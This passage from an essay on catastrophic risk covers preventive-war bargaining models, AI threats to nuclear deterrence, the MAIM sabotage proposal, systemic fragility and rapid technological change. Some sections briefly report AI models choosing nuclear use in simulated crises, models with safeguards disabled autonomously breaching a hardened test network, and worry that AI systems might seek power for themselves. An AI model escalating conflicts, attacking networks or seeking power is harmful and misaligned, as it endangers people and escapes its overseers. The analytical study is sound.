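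Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule makes some people want to destroy the world, so mass surveillance might enlarge the group it is meant to control. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A fictional case is weak evidence, although real extremists have come out of brutal regimes. Bostrom, who calls this group the apocalyptic residual, thinks halving it might lower the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many such people it would take. The same reasoning suggests that doubling it would not raise the risk much either.

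### Why a declining state might start a war

States can already cause mass destruction, so the main question is whether new technology gives them a reason to do so. It is hard to see why rational leaders would ever fight, because war destroys things they could have divided. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to war. For example, suppose two states have an equal chance of winning territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 40 on average to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

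One reason rival states may fail to reach a peaceful settlement is that each knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has an incentive to bluff. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. He could not correct the Russians' mistake without revealing his plans, and they would have had little reason to believe him. Untested technology probably makes such disagreements about relative strength more common, because nobody has seen the new weapons in battle.

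The other reason is that states cannot always trust each other to keep a bargain. A state that is growing stronger may promise to be generous later, but no court can hold it to that promise. A declining state may therefore launch a preventive war, meaning one fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Fearon points out that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger.

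Fearon cites Germany in 1914. German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army, and a stronger Russia could have pressed its interests in the Balkans at the expense of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon does not think that this alone caused the First World War, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but their fear of a stronger Russia made them more willing to risk war.

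In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism can explain pre-emptive war, in which a state attacks to gain the advantage of striking first. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Bostrom's safe first strike is an extreme version of this problem.

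### An illustration with two periods

An example with invented numbers shows why the speed of a shift in power matters. Two states are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The rising state would have a 0.3 chance of winning a war in the first period and a 0.7 chance in the second. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1.

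If the declining state fights at once, it has a 0.7 chance of winning 2, which is worth 1.4, or 1.3 after the cost of the war. If it keeps the peace, it can receive at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, following Fearon, the rising state sets the terms and offers only enough to prevent a war. Fighting would then be worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the declining state, so it is offered 0.2. The declining state fights at once because peace is worth at most 1.2 in total, less than the 1.3 it expects from war.

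| Rising state's chance of winning | Cost of war to declining state | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, then 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | War |
| 0.3, then 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.3, then 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Peace |

Both states would prefer a deal to the war. If fighting also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.1, a war now is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it. The rising state could instead give the declining state the whole first prize and 0.35 of the second, keeping 0.65 for itself. But once it is stronger, it has no reason to hand over more than 0.2, and both states know this in advance.

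The second row shows that peace is possible if power shifts more slowly. But the example favors slow change because it ends after two periods. If there is a third period in which the rising state's chance reaches 0.7 after all, the declining state would get 2.0 from fighting at once and at most 1.9 from peace, so it still fights. With the fast shift, it would get only 1.5 from peace. Slow change therefore weakens the incentive to attack but does not always remove it. It also gives leaders more time to find other solutions, such as the old European practice of letting rivals gain territory as compensation when one power expanded.

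In the third row, war is as destructive as a nuclear war might be, and peace holds even though power shifts quickly. A moderate increase in the cost of war would not have this effect. A more destructive war is less attractive now, but it also makes the declining state's later threats less credible, so that state has to accept worse terms in the second period. In this example, peace becomes possible only when the cost exceeds 0.4.

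The result also depends on who makes the offers. In Powell's version the declining state makes them, which raises the value of peace. If power shifts once and for all by $\Delta$, war destroys a fraction $d$ of everything in dispute, and both states care almost as much about the future as the present, the declining state attacks when

$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

If war destroys a fifth of what the states are fighting over, the rising state's chance of winning has to jump by more than 0.25. If war destroys half, no jump is large enough.

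Nuclear weapons can therefore make war less likely but much worse. If they cut the chance of a war between great powers by nine-tenths but multiply the deaths in such a war by twenty, the expected number of deaths doubles. In a world without nuclear weapons, a fast shift of power might cause a war more easily, but that war would be much less likely to devastate civilisation.

The models fit history only roughly. The United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not until 1949. Some prominent Americans, including von Neumann, favoured attacking first, but the United States never did. American officials also considered a strike on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of those three countries had nuclear weapons.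 North Korea has tested them since 2006, and nobody has attacked it to remove them. The contrast suggests that nuclear weapons deter preventive attacks, although the cases are few and differ in many other ways.

### Could AI make nuclear forces easier to find?

AI might speed up shifts of power and make a nuclear first strike seem less dangerous to the attacker. Deterrence depends largely on submarines and mobile missile launchers that an enemy cannot find. Software could combine data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors to look for them. Bostrom noted in 2019 that advances in sensing and AI were already threatening deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals. The United Kingdom, for example, has four missile submarines and usually only one or two at sea, so a breakthrough in tracking submarines would matter more to it than to Russia.

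In a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that deterrence would probably survive. An attacker would have to destroy almost all of an enemy's weapons at about the same time, using a system that nobody could test under real conditions. For example, if an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, it would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all of them, and on average five would survive. The defender can also use AI, for instance to plan its movements or make decoys more convincing.

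Some of this danger may not be new. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for part of the Cold War his forces knew exactly where every Soviet submarine was. If that is true, those submarines, the Soviet Union's most secure weapons, were more vulnerable than most people believed, and the United States still did not attack. But a government that believes, even wrongly, that it is about to lose its submarines may put more missiles on high alert.

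### Decision time, command systems and verification

A leader who is warned that missiles are coming may have only minutes to decide what to do. AI could give that leader more time by analysing radar and satellite data faster, and it might have recognised the reflected sunlight that caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983. But Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, dismissed that alarm partly because he did not trust the new warning system. Officers who have watched a better system perform well for years may be less willing to doubt it when it fails. A government that expects its enemy to move faster may also feel pressure to let software make more decisions.

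In 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could still influence that decision through advice. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises, and at least one side used a nuclear weapon in nearly all of them. The models may have behaved differently because no lives were at stake, so the results are poor evidence of what a real government would do. They are still a good reason to test such models much more before relying on their advice in a crisis.

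AI may also make it easier to break into the computers that carry warnings and orders. An attack on them could leave a country unable to retaliate, but the attacker could not be sure of that beforehand. Even discovering an intruder might be dangerous, because a government that finds foreign software in its command network cannot easily tell whether the other side is spying or preparing to strike.

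The clearest potential benefit is in checking arms agreements, particularly since New START expired. In 2025 Igor Morić and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists proposed that satellites could replace some inspections on the ground if governments cooperated, for instance by opening missile silos at agreed times. Software could help compare the images. Bostrom also thinks better surveillance could make treaties easier to verify, though he finds it equally plausible that stronger surveillance and policing at home would make conflict between states worse. A further drawback is that information good enough to count another country's mobile launchers may also be good enough to target them.

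Nobody has shown publicly that AI can reliably locate submarines at sea or disable a major power's nuclear command system. The more immediate danger is probably that governments will fear such abilities, or overestimate their own. Better warning systems could reduce this danger, but only if a government's rivals believe it won't use them to prepare an attack.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

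*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligent AI. The first country to develop such a system might gain a decisive advantage over all others, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. The essay puts the chance of this above 50 per cent. No treaty signed beforehand could restrain a country with that much power, so its rivals might prefer to attack while they still could. They would also find it hard to judge how close that country was to building one, because satellites can show the size of a data centre but not what its computers are running.

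The threat could weaken nuclear deterrence even if the weapons still worked. In the two-period illustration, a war that costs 1 destroys half the value of everything in dispute. With a third period and the same fast shift, the declining state would choose war, because fighting would be worth 2.1 − 1 = 1.1 to it and peace would still be worth at most 1. Leaders who believed that losing an AI race meant losing their independence forever might accept risks they would never take in a dispute over a province.

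In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to avoid that choice, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that major powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects, for example through cyberattacks. If each knows that the others will disrupt any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, none has much reason to try. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and say they are not calling for attacks.

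In bargaining terms, sabotage gives the declining state an alternative to war. If sabotage kept the rising state's chance of winning at 0.3 in the second period, the declining state would get 0.6 from fighting then and up to 1.6 from peace. That is better than the 1.3 it would get from fighting at once, as long as the sabotage reduces its payoff by less than 0.3 and does not itself start a war.

That last condition is the hardest to meet. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But it did not settle the dispute, and both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites 15 years later. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them. Sabotage may also be less effective against AI than against centrifuges, because developers can hide copies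 of a finished model in many places.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. A government that does not understand the threat or take it seriously will not be deterred. Nuclear deterrence has had the same weakness. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy remarked that somebody always fails to get the word.

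*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if carefully maintained, can prevent escalation. *Against racing to AGI* replies that both deterrence and an unrestrained race raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and does not decide which is worse. It adds that a long stand-off could encourage governments to build AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals, which might make those systems more likely to seek power for themselves. The importance of this concern depends on whether a stand-off would last long enough to have that effect, which nobody knows because no government has publicly adopted MAIM.

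The LessWrong essay recommends more openness about AI capabilities and better ways for countries to make binding promises. For instance, it suggests that a superintelligent system might refuse to help its own government dominate other nations. That would solve Fearon's problem if rivals could verify it, but they would have to trust a system that another country had built and could perhaps alter. Openness could also backfire, as the essay notes, because a country that learned how far behind it was might attack sooner.

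## How failures spread through interdependent systems

A society can lose its food or electricity without anyone starting a war or carrying out a terrorist attack, if one part of a system breaks and other parts depend on it. Researchers call the danger from such links systemic risk. Useful civilian technology can add to it, so this part of the case against rapid change does not depend on existing weapons.

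### The fragile world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is mostly about inventions that are dangerous by themselves. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argues that harmless inventions could also ruin civilisation as they accumulate, if each one makes the world more efficient but harder to keep running. He conjectures that if technological development continues indefinitely, linked systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is nearly certain.

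Manheim's main example is farming. A family farm once needed people to run it, a blacksmith to make ploughs and horseshoes, and animals to pull the ploughs. Losing any of these would eventually stop the work, but farmers could borrow from their neighbours, and most problems affected one farm at a time. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and software on distant servers. If the servers go down, a maize grower may be unable to control the irrigation, and a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is in stock. The same outage would affect thousands of other farms on the same day. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not critical yet.

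He uses a simple formula for a system that needs all its parts. If there are $N$ parts and part $i$ has a chance $F_i$ of failing in a given period, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1 - F_i)$$

If a system needs every part to work, and the parts fail independently, its chance of working is the product of the parts' chances of working. If each part fails 1 per cent of the time, a system with 3 parts fails about 3 per cent of the time, and one with 100 parts fails about 63 per cent.

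This does not show that the world is becoming more fragile, because parts can become more reliable as their number grows. For the 100-part system to be as dependable as the 3-part one, each part could fail only about 0.03 per cent of the time. An airliner, for example, has far more parts than a biplane had but crashes much less often.

Manheim accepts that his hypothesis would be wrong if any of three assumptions were false. The first is that at least one critical system, such as agriculture or communication, keeps trading resilience for efficiency. The second is that economic growth does not produce so much spare wealth that people can easily afford to make everything robust. The third is that some weaknesses stay hard to find, since engineers who could predict every failure could prepare for each one cheaply. He supports the first assumption with examples more than measurements, and there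 are examples on the other side, such as solar panels with batteries that keep a house lit when the grid fails.

Even if fragility does grow, a worldwide collapse requires three other conditions. People must have lost the simpler alternatives, as when a factory scraps old machinery and the workers who understood it retire. Failures must be rare enough that people build many more systems on top of a weak one before it fails. The failures must also either trigger one another or share a cause. Manheim gives a small example of a shared cause from 2011, when the tsunami shut down a Japanese pigment factory and carmakers discovered that their various metallic paint suppliers all bought from it.

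He also explains why companies might know about such risks and still do too little about them. A company can lose only what it has, but its failure can cost its customers and their customers much more, so it will spend less on protection than would be best for everyone.

The word "indefinitely" makes the hypothesis weaker than it sounds, because over unlimited time even a constant yearly risk would make collapse almost certain. Manheim does not estimate how fast the risk rises, so we cannot infer from his argument whether a collapse is likely this century.

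### Why backups fail together

Keeping a spare for every part greatly reduces the risk if parts and spares fail independently. A part and its spare then fail together only 0.01 per cent of the time, and the 100-part system fails about 1 per cent of the time instead of 63 per cent. But a flood or a design error can disable a part and its spare at once. Jones (2025), in the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, estimates that such shared causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. The table shows how they affect the system's failure rate, assuming that each shared cause affects only one part and its spares.

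| Spares for each part | 3-part system fails | 100-part system fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 63% |
| One, fully independent | 0.03% | 1% |
| One, with a tenth of failures shared | 0.3% | 10% |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | 0.3% | 9.5% |

Adding a second spare barely reduces the risk of failure, because almost all the remaining risk comes from causes that can disable all the units together. Jones recommends spares that use different technology, come from different manufacturers and are kept in different places.

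The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, shows how a backup can fail along with the system it is meant to replace. The rocket carried two identical units that measured its position and movement, one active and one as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both ran the same software, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4. The new rocket's flight path produced a number larger than the software could handle. Both units shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, and an identical spare works well against those.

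Manheim's formula does not measure the chance that everything fails, which is what matters for humanity's survival. As with the separate populations of the past, that chance is tiny if farms fail independently and much larger if a single cause can stop them all.

### When two networks depend on each other

A failure can also spread back and forth between systems. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks of the same size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Links within each network are random. Each power station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

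Suppose some power stations fail. Their partner computers fail too, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers then stop working, which shuts down their partner power stations and breaks up the power network further. This repeats until the damage stops spreading or nothing is left working.

Let $k$ be the average number of links each station or computer has within its own network, and $p$ the fraction that survives the first failure. A single random network keeps a large working cluster as long as $p$ is above $1/k$. Two networks that depend on each other need $p$ to be above about $2.4554/k$. With an average of four links, a single network loses its large cluster only after 75 per cent of its members fail, while the linked pair loses its cluster after about 39 per cent fail. The single network's cluster shrinks gradually as losses approach the threshold. In the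 linked pair, about 31 per cent of the members are still working just before the threshold and almost none just after it, so an engineer watching such a system might get little warning.

The collapse is less abrupt if some computers can run without their power station, for instance on emergency generators. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) shows that if the dependence is weak enough, the pair declines gradually, like a single network. The paper uses Italy's September 2003 blackout as an illustration. That blackout left more than 50 million people without electricity, for less than a day. It began when a power line in Switzerland touched a tree and the load shifted to other lines, so failing computers were at most part of the cause.

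In real power grids, unlike in this model, a failed line's current moves to other lines, perhaps hundreds of miles away, and may overload them. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) included this effect in simulations of the Polish grid, along with a communication network that detects overloaded lines and reduces supply or demand before they fail. Connecting more of the grid to this network made the grid more robust, even when power cuts could knock out some of the communications. Connection did harm only when the loss of a communication link immediately shut down the power equipment attached to it, which good design avoids.

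The best number of links between systems may lie in the middle. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled networks whose members pass on their load when they have too much. Connecting two such networks at a modest number of points cut the chance of a large failure in one of them by 70 per cent, because the other could absorb some of the load. With many more connections, the chance rose again. The connections also added capacity, which let the whole system carry more load and made the largest failures bigger. A grid operator that adds connections to protect its own customers might therefore increase the risk to everyone. These results come from simplified networks, and nobody knows how the world economy's number of links compares with the best one.

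### Global systemic risk and polycrisis

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from power grids to the whole world. It covers disasters that kill at least about a tenth of humanity, a slightly lower threshold than Bostrom's. In its account, a hazard is the event that sets off a disaster, such as a volcanic eruption, and vulnerability is whatever determines how much damage the event does. Amplification is the process by which the damage grows beyond the direct impact. For example, the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in March 2021 and blocked the Suez Canal, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

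Their account also includes latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. Suppose governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. That might work well for decades, but if a war or an economic collapse stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly, just when people were least able to cope.

Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has become more vulnerable for three reasons. It is more connected, with the number of air passengers rising from 2 billion in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. It is less diverse, with food production relying on a few kinds of grain and dominated by a few companies and countries. People also depend more on technology that no individual fully understands. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that connections also protect people from small shocks, and they borrow an image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall.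 Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all do.

Crises can also make each other worse, which some researchers call a polycrisis. The term is useful only if the crises are causally linked, not merely simultaneous. In 2022, for example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the price of natural gas, the main raw material for nitrogen fertiliser. Peter Alexander and colleagues concluded in 2023 that expensive energy and fertiliser did more harm to food supplies than the loss of Ukrainian and Russian exports.

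Arnscheidt and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and do not attach probabilities to it. It helps researchers look for dangers that a list of separate hazards would miss. It cannot show whether the protection that connections give against small shocks outweighs the greater exposure to large ones. Answering that question requires evidence from actual shocks.

### How trade reduced famine

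Suppose ten regions each have a 10 per cent chance of losing half their harvest in any year, and their weather is independent. A region on its own will lose half its food about once a decade. If the regions share everything equally, five must have bad harvests in the same year before anyone loses a quarter of their food, which happens about once in 600 years. But sharing doesn't help if a nuclear winter ruins all ten harvests at once.

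Nineteenth-century India provides evidence that this protection is real. In 1866 famine killed about a million people in Orissa, on the east coast, perhaps a third of its population. Officials were slow to import rice, and by the time they tried, the monsoon had made the ports almost unusable and there were few good roads. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson compared Indian districts before and after railways reached them, and found that a lack of rain was much less likely to cause famine afterwards.

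Famine has since become far less deadly worldwide. By Alex de Waal's count, large famines killed an average of more than 900,000 people a year between 1870 and 1980, and about 75,000 a year from then until the mid-2010s, even though the world's population had grown enormously. Trade contributed to the decline, as did higher incomes, better medicine, international aid and the end of several murderous regimes.

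Trade brings food to people who can pay for it. Merchants exported grain from India during the famine of 1876–78, and from Ireland in the 1840s while about a million people there died. The Irish famine also had the kind of shared cause that makes backups fail at the same time. Millions of poor people lived on a single variety of potato, and a disease that had probably arrived by ship destroyed it across the country.

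Governments can also turn a modest shortage into a large one. In early 2008 India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers. The price of Thai rice rose from under $400 a tonne in January to about $900 in April, although the world's harvest was good. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that such measures caused 45 per cent of the rise in rice prices between 2006 and 2008. By the end of 2008 the price had fallen below $600. Connections between countries spread the panic quickly, but most rice-eating countries still had more food than they would have had without trade.

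### Supply chains in the pandemic

COVID-19 was a much harder test, because it disrupted production in almost every country at about the same time. Global supply chains also helped people get through it. Pfizer's vaccine used 280 components from suppliers in 19 countries, and manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccines by the end of 2021. China increased its daily production of face masks from about 20 million to more than 100 million within a month in early 2020. The volume of world trade in goods fell by about 5 per cent in 2020, less than most economists had feared, and more than recovered the next year.

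Some goods took much longer to recover. Carmakers cancelled orders for computer chips in the spring of 2020, expecting poor sales. When buyers returned sooner than expected, chipmakers had already promised their capacity to makers of laptops and phones. A winter storm in Texas and a factory fire in Japan then cut supplies further. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage reduced car production by 7.7 million vehicles in 2021. World vehicle production did not return to its 2019 level until 2023. Shipping prices were also slow to recover. By Drewry's index, the average cost of sending a 40-foot container rose from about $1,400 in 2019 to more than $10,000 in September 2021, and had fallen to about $2,000 by early 2023.

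The most essential supplies held up best during the pandemic. Farmers harvested a record amount of grain in 2020. The number of hungry people still rose by more than 100 million between 2019 and 2021, by United Nations estimates, largely because people had lost income. Global supply chains can therefore survive a worldwide shock that leaves most workers alive and most factories and farms intact, but the pandemic is little evidence of how they would fare if a shock killed a large share of the people who run them.

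### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, an American company, makes software that looks for signs of hacking. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty update to customers around the world, and computers running Windows began to crash. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, lost a total of $5.4 billion.

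Recovery was slower than the failure because technicians had to repair many machines by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of the affected systems were running again after six days and 99 per cent after ten. Computers running other operating systems or other security software kept working normally. The incident is good evidence that shared software can make distant organisations fail in the same minute. It is also evidence of how quickly people can recover when the damage is limited to software, leaving staff, buildings and the electricity supply intact.

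### Was the Late Bronze Age collapse a failure of this kind?

The eastern Mediterranean was closely connected more than three thousand years ago. Making bronze takes copper and tin, and tin is rare. A ship that sank off Uluburun in southern Turkey around 1300 BC was carrying about ten tonnes of copper and one of tin. Wayne Powell and colleagues concluded in 2022 that about a third of the tin came from Central Asia.

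Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey broke up, the Greek palaces fell, and attackers destroyed the trading city of Ugarit on the Syrian coast, which was never rebuilt. Archaeologists still argue about the cause. Texts mention famine and raiders from the sea, and tree rings that Sturt Manning and colleagues analysed in 2023 show a severe drought in the Hittite heartland from 1198 to 1196 BC.

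The archaeologist Eric Cline argues in *1177 B.C.* (2014) that several disasters together overwhelmed societies that had come to depend on one another. He and Luke Kemp have since described this Late Bronze Age collapse using the same categories that researchers apply to modern global crises, as Arnscheidt and colleagues note. But the evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. If the loss of the tin trade had been decisive, bronze should have become very scarce, yet smiths in much of the region kept making it. The archaeologist Jesse Millek has also argued that about 60 per cent of the destructions that scholars had dated to around 1200 BC either happened at another time or are supported by very weak evidence.

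Connections also helped people at the time. Before the collapse, the pharaoh Merneptah sent grain to the starving Hittites. Egypt survived in a weaker form, and the Phoenician ports in what is now Lebanon later prospered by trading over longer distances than before. Farmers in Greece could grow barley without the palaces, and although their numbers probably fell a great deal, they did not die out. The Shang kingdom in China was flourishing and seems to have been unaffected.

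If Cline is right, the danger from interdependence dates back at least to the Bronze Age. But a worldwide failure would now reach every large society. People are also less able to live without the systems they share. In 1200 BC most families grew their own food, while today more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities. But governments can now detect bad harvests by satellite and ship millions of tonnes of grain across an ocean.

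### How speed adds to fragility

Each new layer of technology depends on the ones below it, and some of those have faults that nobody has noticed. Suppose a hidden fault causes a failure once in ten years on average. If engineers wait ten years before they build the next layer, there is a 63 per cent chance that the fault will cause a failure before they start. If they wait two years, the chance is 18 per cent. Faster development therefore leaves more undiscovered faults in technology that other systems come to rely on. It also replaces old equipment sooner, which removes some faults before they do any damage, so faster development does not always increase the total damage.

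Ariane 5 and CrowdStrike's software each had a dependency that was harmless until circumstances changed. The Ariane software had worked on Ariane 4, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that a ground test using the new flight path would have exposed the error. CrowdStrike's program could supply 20 pieces of information, but an update could require 21. The mismatch existed from February 2024, but no update required the last piece until July.

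Software that many organisations share also spreads mistakes faster than people can react. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1 per cent of customers and waited two hours before sending it to the rest, the update might have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases, which limit the damage from a faulty update. But this update was meant to detect a new method of attack, and computers that wait longer for such an update stay exposed for longer.

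### AI hacking as a shared shock

Improvements in AI are making that choice harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that AI can complete. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year, and two newer models then exceeded both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that these models completed almost all of the longest tasks in the test, so the test can no longer measure their limits well. AISI also said in May that its evidence did not show how such models would perform against well-defended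 networks.

AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in. In results from December 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the part they targeted in every completed run, without human help, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. A typical run by the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168.

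The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

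Because many organisations run the same software, an AI that finds one flaw could use it against thousands of them at once, whereas a skilled human team can attack only a few at a time. Something similar happened without AI in June 2017, when NotPetya, malicious software that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers in ten days. Its copies of one essential set of records were synchronised with each other, and the attack wiped all of them except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline.

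Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and a company can test its own network with full knowledge of how it works. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly people act. The NCSC advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, keep tested backups, and be able to isolate damaged systems while essential services keep running. Large defensive projects take longer. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency in Britain, is building an AI-powered national defence against hacking that may take five years. Fixing flaws within hours leaves little time for testing, so efforts to prevent attacks could cause more accidents like CrowdStrike's.

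### Whether fragility alone could be existential

A failure becomes deadly on a large scale if it stops something essential for longer than stocks last. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that world grain stocks equal roughly 30 per cent of a year's use, and China holds more than half of them. The CrowdStrike outage was too short to cause deaths on that scale, and the chip shortage cut the supply of new cars, which people can live without. There is no modern case of something vital failing worldwide for years.

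Such a failure could still devastate civilisation. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser kept nearly half of humanity alive. If the fertiliser factories stopped for several years, deaths could exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation, although people could replace some of the lost food by eating grain that now feeds animals. But it is hard to see why every factory would stay shut for so long if nothing else had gone wrong, since the engineers would still be alive and would want to restart them.

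Extinction is much less plausible. Sarah Lowder and colleagues estimated in 2021 that farms smaller than two hectares grow about a third of the world's food. Many of these farmers buy fertiliser or seed and would suffer badly without it, but a computer network failure would not starve them all. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that small, scattered groups of survivors might die out later, for instance if they had too few people to cooperate effectively. That would require a far deeper collapse than any known technological failure has caused. Survivors might still be able to rebuild even if, as Manheim argues, people cannot easily return to older technology.

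Fragility therefore seems more dangerous for making other disasters worse than for causing them. The famine toll in Xia and colleagues' simulations of nuclear war, for example, depends heavily on the assumption that countries stop trading food. A pandemic that killed many power workers or sailors could do similar indirect harm. Rapid technological change can raise these losses by creating untested dependencies, even if it never produces a new weapon. It can also reduce the losses if people use inventions to store more food, diversify their suppliers and keep essential services running without the network.

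## What happens when technology speeds up and institutions do not

Companies that have to fix software flaws within hours have little time to test the fixes. Governments would face the same problem on a larger scale if technology in general sped up while people still thought and negotiated at their usual pace. Von Neumann's argument about a crowded planet already relied on fixed human reaction times. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse take the idea further. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

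### The twentieth century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that every discovery, invention and political movement from 1925 to 2025 had arrived by 1935. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year.

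If the events of the Cold War had unfolded ten times faster, but people and institutions had made decisions at the same speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. On average, there would have been more than one nuclear close call a year.

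Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis. He later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". His judgement is plausible, because several advisers who first wanted to bomb Cuba changed their minds between 16 October 1962, when the president learned of the missiles, and 22 October, when he announced a naval blockade. At ten times the speed, those six days would have lasted about 14 hours.

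In the thought experiment of the compressed century, the added danger comes from people handling each crisis worse, not from having more crises per year. The 13 near misses that Chatham House counted would fit into about five years, but there would still be 13 of them. If each carried a 5 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war every time would still be about 1 in 2. If haste doubled the risk from each to 10 per cent, that chance would fall to about 1 in 4.

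### Why only an uneven speed-up matters

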